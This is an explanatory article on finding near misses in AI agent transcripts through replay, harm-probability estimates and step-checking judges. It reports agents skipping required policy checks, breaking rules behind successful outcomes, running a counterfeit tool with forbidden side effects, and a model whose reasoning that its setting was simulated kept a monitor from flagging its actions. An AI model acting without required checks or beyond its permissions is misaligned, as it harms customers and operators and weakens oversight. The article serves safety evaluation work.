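# Replaying AI Agent Transcripts to Find Near Misses

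## Agent transcripts and the idea of a near miss

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, running code or sending an email, and chooses each action based on the result of the last one. Most agents leave a transcript, which is the ordered record of one run. Developers often read transcripts to find out why a run failed. Some successful runs deserve the same attention, because the agent skipped a safeguard without causing harm, or stopped short of harm at a point where it would usually have continued. Such a run is called a near miss because it ended without harm, but the agent's conduct would have led to harm under conditions that could easily have held. One way to find near misses is to replay transcripts, which means restarting the agent from a point in the transcript and letting it continue, often after changing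 one of the conditions it faced.

### How an agent works

The language model at the core of an agent only produces text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding software that assembles the model's input, carries out its actions and keeps track of where the task stands. The agent works in a loop. The harness gives the model its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions the model may request by name. The model writes some reasoning and then either answers the user or issues a tool call, which names a tool and the values to run it with. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model takes its next turn. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the run hits a limit on time or cost.

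*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the case of an airline's customer-service agent. The airline refunds a cancelled booking if the customer made it within the past 24 hours or has travel insurance, which this customer does not. The customer gives a reservation number, says that the booking dates from this morning and asks to cancel. The agent has one tool that looks up a reservation, including the time of booking, and another that cancels it. A careful agent would look up the reservation and check the booking time against the policy before cancelling. This agent cancels the booking and refunds the money without looking it up. The customer is telling the truth, so the refund is due and the airline's database ends up as it should. If the customer had booked last week, the same conduct would have given away money that the airline did not owe.

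Ordinary testing tends to miss this. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the systems the agent worked on. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome catches an agent that reports work it never did, but it does not catch the airline agent's skipped check, because the outcome is correct. Rabinovich and colleagues found correct outcomes with skipped checks of this kind in 8 to 17 percent of the runs in which an agent tried to change a record.

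A single good outcome is also weak evidence because an agent behaves differently from one run to the next, even on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of attempts. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. A developer who saw only those three successes could easily conclude that the agent was reliable.

### What a transcript contains and what it lacks

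Developers also call a transcript a trace or a trajectory. OpenAI's *Trace grading* defines a trace as the end-to-end log of an agent's decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. For the airline run, the transcript would contain the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, including the refund policy), the customer's message, any reasoning that the operator kept, the cancellation call, the tool's confirmation and the agent's closing message. It would not contain the booking date, because the agent never asked for it. A reader can therefore see that the agent skipped the check, but would need the airline's database to learn whether the customer's story was true.

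Many transcripts are missing more than that. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems generally keep inputs, outputs and timings, but less consistently keep the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. Analysts can guess at what a system failed to record, but they cannot recover it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that produced its action, so even a complete record of the reasoning needs careful reading.

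The worst gaps for a replay are in the record of the agent's surroundings. Tool results may be incomplete, and the state of outside systems often goes unrecorded. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, a web-browsing agent's log consists of screenshots, which may not show whether the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. They recommend that developers record each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also ask for the exact model version, the temperature (a setting for how random the model's word choices are) and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its random choices). Without these, an investigator who reruns the agent and sees different behaviour cannot easily tell whether chance or a changed system caused it.

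Even the model's name may not show exactly which model ran, because a provider can change the model behind it. TRACE, the logging framework in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), therefore stores both the name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports. It also saves every tool call, every change to the files in the agent's workspace, and the full input assembled before each model call. That comes close to a complete record for an agent working in a temporary folder on one machine. An airline's reservation system is much harder to capture, because thousands of other people are changing it at the same time.

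Some records are also deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. A near miss usually isn't flagged, so its transcript would tend to be deleted after 30 days.

### Near misses in aviation and nuclear power

For about half a century, other industries have studied accidents that almost happened. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). An incident on a United Airlines flight that October had foreshadowed the crash, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, word of it had stayed inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting scheme in 1975. The scheme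 received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, and the airline pilots' union objected to the regulator receiving the information at all. NASA took over the scheme in 1976 as a neutral custodian.

The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System is voluntary and confidential. The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for most inadvertent violations if the person reports within ten days. By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and had issued 7,436 safety alerts based on them. But most reports are unverified and many incidents go unreported, so the FAA advises against using the database to measure trends. It recommends using the reports to find hazards and accident precursors that merit further analysis. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example of how another field collects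 such reports.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went further and put a number on each event. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure. Reviewers go through the event reports that power plants have to file and screen out about 85 percent of them. For events that survive a closer look, analysts take a risk model of the particular plant, alter it to match what went wrong, and calculate

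P(core damage | the observed event),

the conditional probability that the reactor core would have suffered damage, given what did happen. Where equipment was out of order but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event that reaches one in a million generally counts as a precursor, and one that reaches one in a thousand as a significant precursor. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1985, the reactor lost its main supply of feedwater and an operator error cut off the emergency supply as well, before the crew restored it. The core survived. The NRC puts the conditional probability of damage at one in a hundred.

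One of the NRC's illustrations closely resembles the airline case. A reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and every system the operators need works as designed. Twenty days later a backup cooling system fails a routine test, and engineers conclude that it would also have failed during the shutdown if the operators had needed it. The unchecked booking date is a similar missing safeguard, which did no harm because the customer happened to be honest.

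It is less clear how well near misses predict accidents. Safety training often cites a ratio that Herbert Heinrich proposed in the early twentieth century, of 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for every major injury. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care in India, notes that this ratio was only an estimate, though people call it a law. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights, but very few of these errors lead to an accident, the management researcher Peter Madsen said in The Enterprise's *BYU study*. Counting errors therefore reveals little about danger unless someone also works out how close each error came to causing harm, a step that the NRC's method adds.

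The evidence for acting on near misses is stronger than the evidence for any fixed ratio. *Relationship Between Companies' Responses to Near-Miss Reports and Turnover Intentions of Workers* cites several studies in which investigating near misses and fixing their causes reduced later serious accidents at work. But organisations often fail to do this. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how airlines respond, using data on 64 carriers from 1990 to 2007, according to The Enterprise. It found that airlines improved after their own and other carriers' accidents, but learned from near misses only where the signs of danger were obvious. People are much more likely to find a near miss reassuring than alarming, according to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*. An airline has even less cause for alarm when an agent's near miss ends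 in a correct refund.

### From a transcript to a finding

AI agents are easier to study for near misses than pilots or reactors, for two reasons. Their software can record every run, so nobody has to volunteer a report. A developer who has kept enough of the record can also come close to returning an agent to a past situation with one input changed, as often as the budget allows, whereas nobody can return a flight crew to a past flight.

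Analysts first screen the transcripts for runs that ended well although the agent acted without information it needed, since replaying every transcript would be expensive. They then restore the situation just before the cancellation, including the conversation, the database and the model version. In some replays they change nothing. This is called resampling, and it shows how often the agent skips the lookup by chance. In others they make a perturbation, a deliberate change to one condition. Here they might move the booking date in the database back a week and leave the customer's message as it was, so that the agent could discover the problem only through the lookup. They then check whether the agent still pays the refund. One improper refund proves that harm was possible, but not that it was likely, so analysts then estimate the harm probability, which is the chance that this conduct ends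 in harm, averaged over a stated distribution of conditions. Developers can respond by blocking cancellations until the agent has looked up the date, or by training the model on such cases. If they train it, they then run a held-out test, which uses cases that were not in the training, in case the model has learned only to pass the replays.

Much of the public evidence on these stages comes from test runs and benchmarks, not from customer deployments. Real transcripts contain private messages and confidential business data, which public incident databases usually leave out. Wang, Sun and colleagues list 18 public datasets of agent runs and describe only one, a collection of coding sessions called SWE-chat, as real-world. Many of the datasets also concentrate on failures, while near misses are found among the successes. Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated 96 supposedly failed runs, found one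 with a correct answer and a faulty procedure, and left it out of their outcome statistics. The airline case is also a simulation. Rabinovich and colleagues gave six models 50 tasks each, four times over, with another model, GPT-4.1, playing the customer. Such runs can show that an agent skips a check, but not how often real customers misstate the date of a booking, which heavily affects the probability of harm.

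## When a successful action counts as lucky

The airline agent's refund was correct because the customer happened to tell the truth about the booking date. To say how lucky that was, an analyst has to work out how often the same behavior would have ended badly.

### Harm probability

Let *a* stand for what the agent does, and *c* for the conditions under which it does it, such as the true date of the booking. Let harm(a, c) be 1 if that conduct causes harm under those conditions and 0 if it does not. Conditions differ from one customer to the next, so the analyst also needs a distribution D, which states how common each condition is. The harm probability is the average of harm(a, c) over D:

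H(a, D) = Σ D(c) × harm(a, c),

where the sum runs over all the conditions in D. A near miss is a harmless run whose harm probability exceeds a threshold that the analyst set beforehand.

For example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 customers who claim a same-day booking actually booked earlier and have no insurance. An agent that cancels on the customer's word pays an improper refund to each of them, so its harm probability is 1 in 1,000. An agent that looks up the date and follows the policy has a harm probability of zero, provided the database is right. Both runs end in the same refund when the customer is eligible, but with a threshold of 1 in 10,000, only the run without the lookup is a near miss. If the airline handles 100,000 such requests a year at $300 each, skipping the lookup costs it about $30,000 a year.

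The threshold should be lower where the harm is worse. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) calculate risk as the probability that an agent violates a constraint multiplied by the expected severity of the violation. An analyst can get the same effect by letting harm(a, c) be the size of the loss, which comes to 30 cents per request in the airline example. For an agent that might wipe a hospital's records, a one-in-a-million chance could be too high.

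The analyst also has to decide what to hold fixed. A sensible rule is to keep everything the agent had seen when it acted and vary only what it had not seen. The customer's message stays the same, and the booking date varies. If the analyst also fixed the booking date at its true value, every harmless run would have a harm probability of zero, because the action did no harm under the actual conditions.

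The philosopher Duncan Pritchard defends a similar account of luck in *The modal account of luck*. On his view, an event is lucky if it happened but would not have happened in some close possible worlds, meaning situations that differ only slightly from the real one. A lottery win is lucky because the ticket would have lost if a few balls had fallen differently. But a small change can still be very unlikely. *On luck and modality*, a critique of such accounts, points out that a losing ticket is also only a few balls away from winning, yet an ordinary loser has not had terrible luck. Harm probability avoids this problem because it depends on how common a condition is, regardless of the size of the change. The critique also gives a reason to set the threshold well below one half. Someone who survives Russian roulette is lucky, even though five of the six chambers were empty.

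### Outcome bias

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician performs a heart operation that would relieve a 55-year-old man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Seven of the eight students who were asked said that the outcome should not count, but all seven showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

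Outcomes are still evidence about how common a condition is. In an example from Baron and Hershey, you learn something about a deck of unknown make-up by drawing a red card, but you learn nothing about an ordinary deck. In the same way, a long record of honest customers should lower the airline's estimate of how many misstate the date, though one honest customer should hardly change it.

Language models can also learn the wrong lesson from chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested 11 models on scripted runs in which an agent chose between two tools, one more reliable than the other. Each model wrote a lesson from a run, and a fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run after seeing the lesson and both tools' success records. When the lesson came from a chance failure of the better tool, the models picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared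 with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. The study detected no such effect from lessons written after a lucky success of the worse tool, which is mildly reassuring for near misses. However, these models could check the lesson against a record of several hundred runs, whereas an airline that has seen only correct refunds has no such record of false dates.

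Whether a bad outcome deserves more blame is a separate question, which philosophers call the problem of moral luck. Baron and Hershey accept that there can be good reasons to punish worse results more severely, partly because the damage may indicate how careless someone was. An airline may likewise treat a run that lost money as more urgent than one that did not, even though skipping the lookup was equally likely to cause harm in both.

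### Three sources of luck

A run can end well because the agent's random choices happened to work out, because something it did not check happened to be true, or because someone else stepped in, and each case needs a different replay.

**Random choices by the agent.** Suppose a customer who booked last week claims to have booked this morning, and the agent looks up the date and refuses the refund. Nothing is wrong with that run. But if the analyst resamples it ten times and the agent cancels without looking in seven of them, the refusal was lucky. Here the conduct to assess is the agent's whole way of acting in that situation. If it takes action *a* with probability π(a), its harm probability is

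Σ π(a) × H(a, D).

The estimate for this dishonest customer is 0.7. If the agent skips the lookup equally often with all customers who claim a same-day booking, the average across them is 0.7 × 0.001, or 7 in 10,000.

Luck of this kind is common in benchmark results. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a gap like this as a sign that success depends heavily on chance exploration. But five runs give only a rough estimate. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the exercise on 50 of the tasks, 46 percent had unstable results, compared with 25 percent of the full 87.

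Reruns can also differ because the environment changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this with simulated tools that always return the same result for the same call, so any remaining variation comes from the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separately examines ambiguous instructions, which an agent may interpret differently from one run to the next.

Resampling does not reveal luck that depends on facts the agent did not check. If the agent always cancels without checking the booking date the customer gives, a hundred unchanged replays of the original airline run will produce a hundred correct refunds, because the customer gives the true date in all of them. The analyst has to change the booking date, and then learn from another source, such as the airline's records, how often customers misstate it.

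A near-miss replay changes a fact that affects the right answer, unlike an ordinary robustness test. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by changing things that should not affect the answer, such as the order of fields in a database or the wording of a request. An agent that cancelled every booking on request could do very well on the robustness test and still pay every improper refund.

A success can count as lucky when something outside the agent prevented the harm. A reviewer may stop the refund, a filter may block the tool call, or the run may hit its time limit before the agent gets to the cancellation. To find out what the agent would have done, the analyst replays the run with the safeguard switched off or the time limit raised, in a copy of the system where no real money moves. A separate test then measures how often the safeguard works. If a reviewer catches 95 of every 100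 improper refunds (another invented figure), the harm probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, which is below the example's threshold. A report should give both probabilities, because the first is for the agent alone and the second includes the reviewer.

That calculation assumes that the reviewer has better information than the agent had. A reviewer who reads only the conversation sees the same false date and may well believe it too. Rabinovich and colleagues describe a stronger safeguard, in which code looks up the booking before each cancellation and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

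### Cases that resemble near misses

The heart operation shows that an action with a high probability of harm is not always a mistake. A successful operation would count as a near miss at any threshold below 8 percent. But the man can expect about 10 more years without surgery and, on a rough calculation, 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years with it, so the physician's risk was justified. Before treating a near miss as a fault, an analyst should compare the agent's conduct with the best alternative it had at the time. The airline agent was not justified in skipping the booking lookup, which takes a moment and removes nearly all the risk. Skipping it might be justified if the reservation system were down and the 24-hour window were about to close.

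Some rule breaches carry almost no risk. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. In some runs, the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. The outcome was right every time, presumably because the agent still checked the customer's eligibility afterwards. In others, it skipped the eligibility check and refunded the full price, which was correct for some items but wrong for those with a restocking fee. Both faults are breaches, but only skipping the eligibility check can produce a near miss. Breaches can therefore far outnumber near misses. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of reported successes.

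Whether a caught error counts as a near miss depends on how reliable the catch was. If code checks every cancellation against the booking date, an agent's attempt to cancel an old booking has little chance of doing harm. But if a reviewer opens only one case in ten and happened to open that one, the airline was lucky and the error was a near miss.

Correct answers an agent reached by bad reasoning are harder to classify. Sediqin and colleagues looked for passing runs where the right value appeared in the answer but in nothing the agent had read or computed. They found this in 1 of 22 passes by Claude Opus 5 and 10 of 21 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these answers may have been guesses, which would fail on a similar task with different numbers. But a model that can reliably do a sum without writing it down would produce the same kind of transcript, and its harm probability would be low. Only replays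 with different inputs would distinguish guesses from unwritten calculations.

Scores for the quality of an agent's work have the same limitation. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 successful coding runs, largely on how closely each resembled other successful runs and how orderly it was. It labelled the lowest-scoring 122 runs (10.7 percent) "Lucky Passes". Of those, 41 were partial fixes that passed because the tests had gaps and could easily cause trouble later. Another 15 were valid solutions that took an unusual route.

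An agent may skip a check because it can infer the answer, and whether its success then counts as lucky depends on how often the inference is wrong. Rabinovich and colleagues found agents that relied on the payment method recorded in the original reservation without confirming which methods the customer had on file. That inference is usually sound, but the card may have expired. At the example's threshold, the run is a near miss if the recorded method is out of date in 1 case in 50, but not if it is out of date in 1 case in 100,000. A method that only searches the transcript for a missing lookup would flag both.

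In the other case, the agent looks up the booking, sees today's date and cancels, but would also have cancelled if it had seen last week's date. Its transcript looks perfect, but its harm probability is the same 1 in 1,000 as that of the agent that never looked, so the definition correctly counts the run as a near miss. The definition gives this result only if "conduct" includes how the agent would respond to other results. A list of the agent's actions does not show this, so the analyst has to replay the run with a different date in the lookup result. Mohammadi's simulated desk includes the corresponding failure, in which the agent checks the authorised refund and then pays a different amount.

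### Who chooses the conditions?

All of these verdicts depend on D, and a critic could argue that this makes them arbitrary:

1. Every action causes harm under some conditions. Even the careful agent pays an improper refund if the database holds the wrong date.
2. Whether a harmless run is a near miss therefore depends on how common those conditions are, and so on D.
3. The facts of a single run are compatible with many choices of D.
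4. No fact settles which choice is right, so the analyst simply picks one.
5. The verdict therefore reflects the analyst's choice and is not a finding about the run.

*On luck and modality* makes much the same argument against Pritchard, using an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. Sophie buries her treasure in the only spot on the island's northwest corner where roses will grow. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing about it, digs there to plant a rose bush and finds the treasure. Vincent was bound to find it if we hold fixed the soil and both people's reasons for planting roses, but he was lucky if we let these vary. Someone who knew every fact about every possible world would still have to decide what to hold fixed. Pritchard picks out the salient features case by case and accepts some vagueness, but the paper replies that it is often unclear which features are salient.

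For an agent, we can reasonably solve part of the problem by holding fixed what the agent had seen. We still have to choose which group of customers to average over. The table applies the threshold of 1 in 10,000 to several choices of group, again with invented figures.

| Conditions in D | Customers who misstate the date | Improper refunds per 100,000 requests | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This customer only, now known to be honest | None | 0 | No |
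| Frequent business travellers | 1 in 50,000 | 2 | No |
| Everyone who claims a same-day booking | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Yes |
| The same group, after word spreads that the agent never checks | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | Yes |

An airline can estimate how often customers misstate their booking date by checking past claims of a same-day booking against its database, so it is too strong to say that no fact settles the choice. This check rules out wild guesses about the rate, but the airline still has to decide whose requests to count. Logs are also a poor guide to rare events. If 1 customer in 1,000 misstates the date, a log of 1,000 requests has a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of containing no such customer. And logs from a time when staff checked every date won't show how customers behave once they learn that staff no longer check.

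Another reply is to use the company's written policy as the standard. If the policy makes refunds depend on the booking date, the company has already decided that the date matters, so the analyst has good grounds to vary it. But a policy rarely states how often customers get the date wrong, so the analyst usually can't get a probability from it. It may also contain obsolete rules, and it will not cover dangers the company failed to foresee.

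Analysts can also report results for several distributions, as the table does. If a run is a near miss under all the plausible ones, the choice among them does not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes, the analyst can report the threshold at which it changes. In the airline example, the harm probability of skipping the lookup equals the share of customers who misstate the date, so the run is a near miss if that share is above 1 in 10,000. Readers who know the airline's customers can then judge for themselves, although the analyst still decided which distributions were plausible.

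The critic is right that a run is a near miss only relative to a distribution and a threshold. But once the analyst has stated both, whether the harm probability exceeds the threshold is a question of fact. Some comparisons do not depend on the distribution. An agent that looks up the date and follows the policy pays an improper refund only if the customer's claim and the database are both wrong, while an agent that skips the lookup pays one whenever the claim is wrong. The careful agent therefore pays no more improper refunds than the other under any row of the table.

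## Finding unchecked actions by reading transcripts

If an agent cancels a booking without looking it up, the transcript shows a cancellation with no lookup before it. Software can find the missing lookup without rerunning the agent, if it can determine which lookup the agent needed. Rabinovich and colleagues at IBM Research derive the required lookup from the written policy of the company using the agent.

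### From a written policy to a search

Their method builds on ToolGuard, an earlier system that blocks actions that break company policy. A language model reads the policy document, matches each rule to the tools it restricts, and writes short programs, known as guards, for the tools that change records. The guard for the cancellation tool fetches the reservation and checks whether the customer booked within the past 24 hours. Rabinovich and colleagues run these guards on transcripts of finished runs instead of on live calls:

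1. Find a call that changes a record, such as the cancellation.
2. Run the guard for that tool with the values the agent used, such as the reservation number.
3. Whenever the guard needs a fact, such as the booking time, search the earlier part of the transcript for a tool result that contains it.
4. If there is none, the agent acted without the fact. If the run still ended in the correct state, count it as a near miss.

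An agent can often learn the same fact in several ways. If it had already listed all the customer's reservations in full, for instance, it would have the booking time. Let F be the facts that the guard needs, and R(f) the set of lookups that would supply fact f. The agent's call was adequately informed if

for every f in F, at least one lookup in R(f) comes before the call.

The customer's own statements never count as a source. In another of the researchers' examples, a patient booking a clinic appointment gives a customer number and mentions being a Gold member, which affects the price. Nearly every agent accepts the membership claim without checking it.

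The search finds only candidates for near misses, because it does not measure how often customers misstate such facts. It also does not flag an agent that looks up the booking but would ignore a bad date.

### Results on the airline tasks

The tasks came from a corrected version of the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. Each model produced 200 runs. The table compares near misses with open violations, in which the agent broke a rule and ended in the wrong state.

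| Agent | Runs with a state-changing call | Near misses (share of those runs) | Open violations (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 98 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

GPT-5 Chat had the fewest open violations and the most near misses. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between the two rates, so a developer can't assume that an agent with few violations is checking its facts. But six models are too few to rule out a relation, and the counts are small, since 17.3 percent of 98 runs is only 17. Qwen's low figure is also doubtful because it tried to change records far more often than the others, even where the policy forbade it, and this made the denominator larger.

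Agents often skipped `get_flight_status()`, more than any other check. They must confirm that a flight's status is "available" before moving a passenger to it. The researchers had added this lookup tool and one other to the benchmark, so the near-miss rate depends partly on which lookups the testers provide.

To measure the accuracy of the search, one of the researchers read about 400 runs by two of the agents and found near misses in 7 percent, or about 28 runs. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are real near misses, and recall is the share of real near misses that the search flags. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.00 on both. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but its precision was only 0.41 for one agent and 0.35 for the other because it often missed lookups that the agent had made. Its results would have put the near-miss rates at 17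 and 20 percent instead of 7. The researchers also had a model search each transcript directly, which gave precision between 0.74 and 1.00 and recall between 0.71 and 1.00.

The researchers used Claude's program for the main results. Its perfect score is encouraging but rests on only 28 flags. A program with a true precision of 92 percent would get all 28 right about one time in ten. The researchers also picked this program as the best of four options on the same runs.

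The evidence also comes from one benchmark and one annotator. Any mistake in a guard carries over into the search. The method covers only rules that a programmer could write as code and that govern changes to records, which excludes others such as rules about what an agent may disclose.

### Other successes reached by faulty procedure

Other studies from 2026 report faulty procedure behind much larger shares of successes, mostly because they count more kinds of fault. Success here means that the final state is right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term "false success" for a different case, in which an agent claims to have finished a task but has not.

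Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, had GPT-5 judge successful airline and retail runs by three models. A run failed if it broke any one of six requirements, which covered what the agent told the customer as well as what it did. For example, an agent that made the right booking but misdescribed the airline's rules would fail. The range of 27 to 78 percent mentioned earlier is based on this broad definition, with GPT-5 at the low end and Mistral Large 3 at the high end. The researchers then read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on 94 to 95 percent of them. That is good precision, but it does not measure how many faulty runs the judge passed. They also found a few runs that had succeeded by accident, because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action and the action never ran.

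A broad definition can hide the serious cases among harmless ones. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, had a model extract rules from the agent's instructions and then check transcripts against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect score, 48 (83 percent) broke at least one rule. But the most prominent fault, writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, is unlikely to hurt anyone. It happened 449 times across 128 of the model's 140 runs. The same method found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, skipped a required check of the customer's identity, and these would be much more useful to replay.

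The best evidence for newer models comes from *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026). *BABA-Bench* simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helped a patient obtain care. A program checks every action as the agent takes it, including whether the agent has the patient's permission and whether a confirmed source supports each fact it uses. In 921 of 1,974 runs across 14 models, the agent achieved everything the patient needed, but it broke a rule in 254 of those 921 runs (28 percent). Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcome in 81.6 percent of its runs and did so without breaking a rule in 52.5 percent.

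Only some of those 254 runs resemble the airline case. In 126 runs, the agent acted or sent a message without the evidence it needed. That is 14 percent of all successes, within IBM's range of 8 to 17 percent, although the tasks and denominators differ. In 164 runs, the agent lacked a permission (some runs had both faults). An agent that shares a patient's records without consent has already done harm, so that run is not a near miss.

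Where no written policy exists, analysts can compare a run with other successful runs of the same task, as Sahoo and colleagues did for coding agents. They merged the successful runs into a map of known routes to a solution and scored each run against a map built from the others. They labelled between 0.5 and 23.2 percent of successes lucky, depending on the model. But they needed at least five successful runs per task, and 13 of their 60 tasks had fewer. The map also won't include a check that every agent skips.

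Some weaknesses leave no sign in the transcript. *SINGED* (2026) describes trials in which agents could pick up a counterfeit tool that did the job but also had a forbidden side effect, such as an extra web request. Agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 trials and completed the task every time. Seven of the 20 models never ran it when they had three sources to choose from, but ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only source. Their transcripts from the three-source trials would not have shown this weakness.

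### What a judge needs to see

One way to screen transcripts with little compute is to show a language model the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and ask whether the agent handled the case well. Mohammadi tested this on 400 runs from the simulated support desk, 100 correct and 300 with an inserted fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the reply was identical to the one in the matching correct run. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type.

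That looks like partial success, but the judge was guessing. It had received exactly the same text for the correct run, so it flagged both or neither. Mohammadi therefore recommends a different measure, called paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their matching correct runs flagged.

For these 200 faults, Δ was zero. The judge also flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, recall on the same faults fell to 20–26 percent, and Δ stayed at zero. A better model would not help, because no judge can detect a fault that doesn't appear in anything it sees.

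The same model did far better when it saw every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs, so Δ was 1. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, Δ fell to 0.69, so the instructions mattered as well as the access. The step-checking judge was still poor at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to each of 50 replies, and the judge caught one of the promises all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A majority vote over three passes tripled the cost and brought no measurable gain, because most of the misses recurred each time. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its recall was excellent but its flags were no use for telling faulty runs from correct ones.

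Inserted faults may also be easier to spot than natural ones. Mohammadi ran the 14-billion-parameter model as the agent 60 times, and a rule checker found faults in 13 runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of those 13, but 44 of the 50 early stops inserted by hand. The same model was both agent and judge, so a different judge might do better.

Reading the agent's reasoning can help a monitor catch harmful actions or cause it to miss them. Anthropic ran a monitor over transcripts from several security incidents. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could read this reasoning, and about 50 percent when Anthropic removed the reasoning. In another incident, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had written about the harm it had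 caused. Screening each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, would guard against both problems.

### Precision when near misses are rare

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if near misses are rare enough. Let p be the share of transcripts that contain a near miss, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other transcripts that the screen flags. Then

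precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Mohammadi calculates each judge's precision for a support desk where 5 percent of runs are faulty. The judge that read only the reply would have a precision of 0.09, so about ten of every eleven flags would be wrong. The step-checking judge would have a precision of 1.00 if it never raised false alarms. But a judge with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent could plausibly get through a test of 100 correct runs without a false alarm, and at that rate its precision would be 0.55.

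Serious near misses are probably much rarer than 5 percent. Suppose 1 in 1,000 transcripts contains one, and a screen has 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The table shows the results of running a million transcripts through this screen and then through another that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently.

| | Near misses | Other transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
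| Before screening | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After one screen | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| After both screens | 810 | 100 | 89% |

Using two screens makes the flags worth reading, but it loses 190 near misses instead of 100. The gain depends on the screens making independent errors. If both use similar models and prompts, many false alarms will pass both.

### Anthropic's search for incidents

In 2026, Anthropic ran a very large two-stage search for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during tests. Those cases are actual incidents, but a search for near misses would face the same problems.

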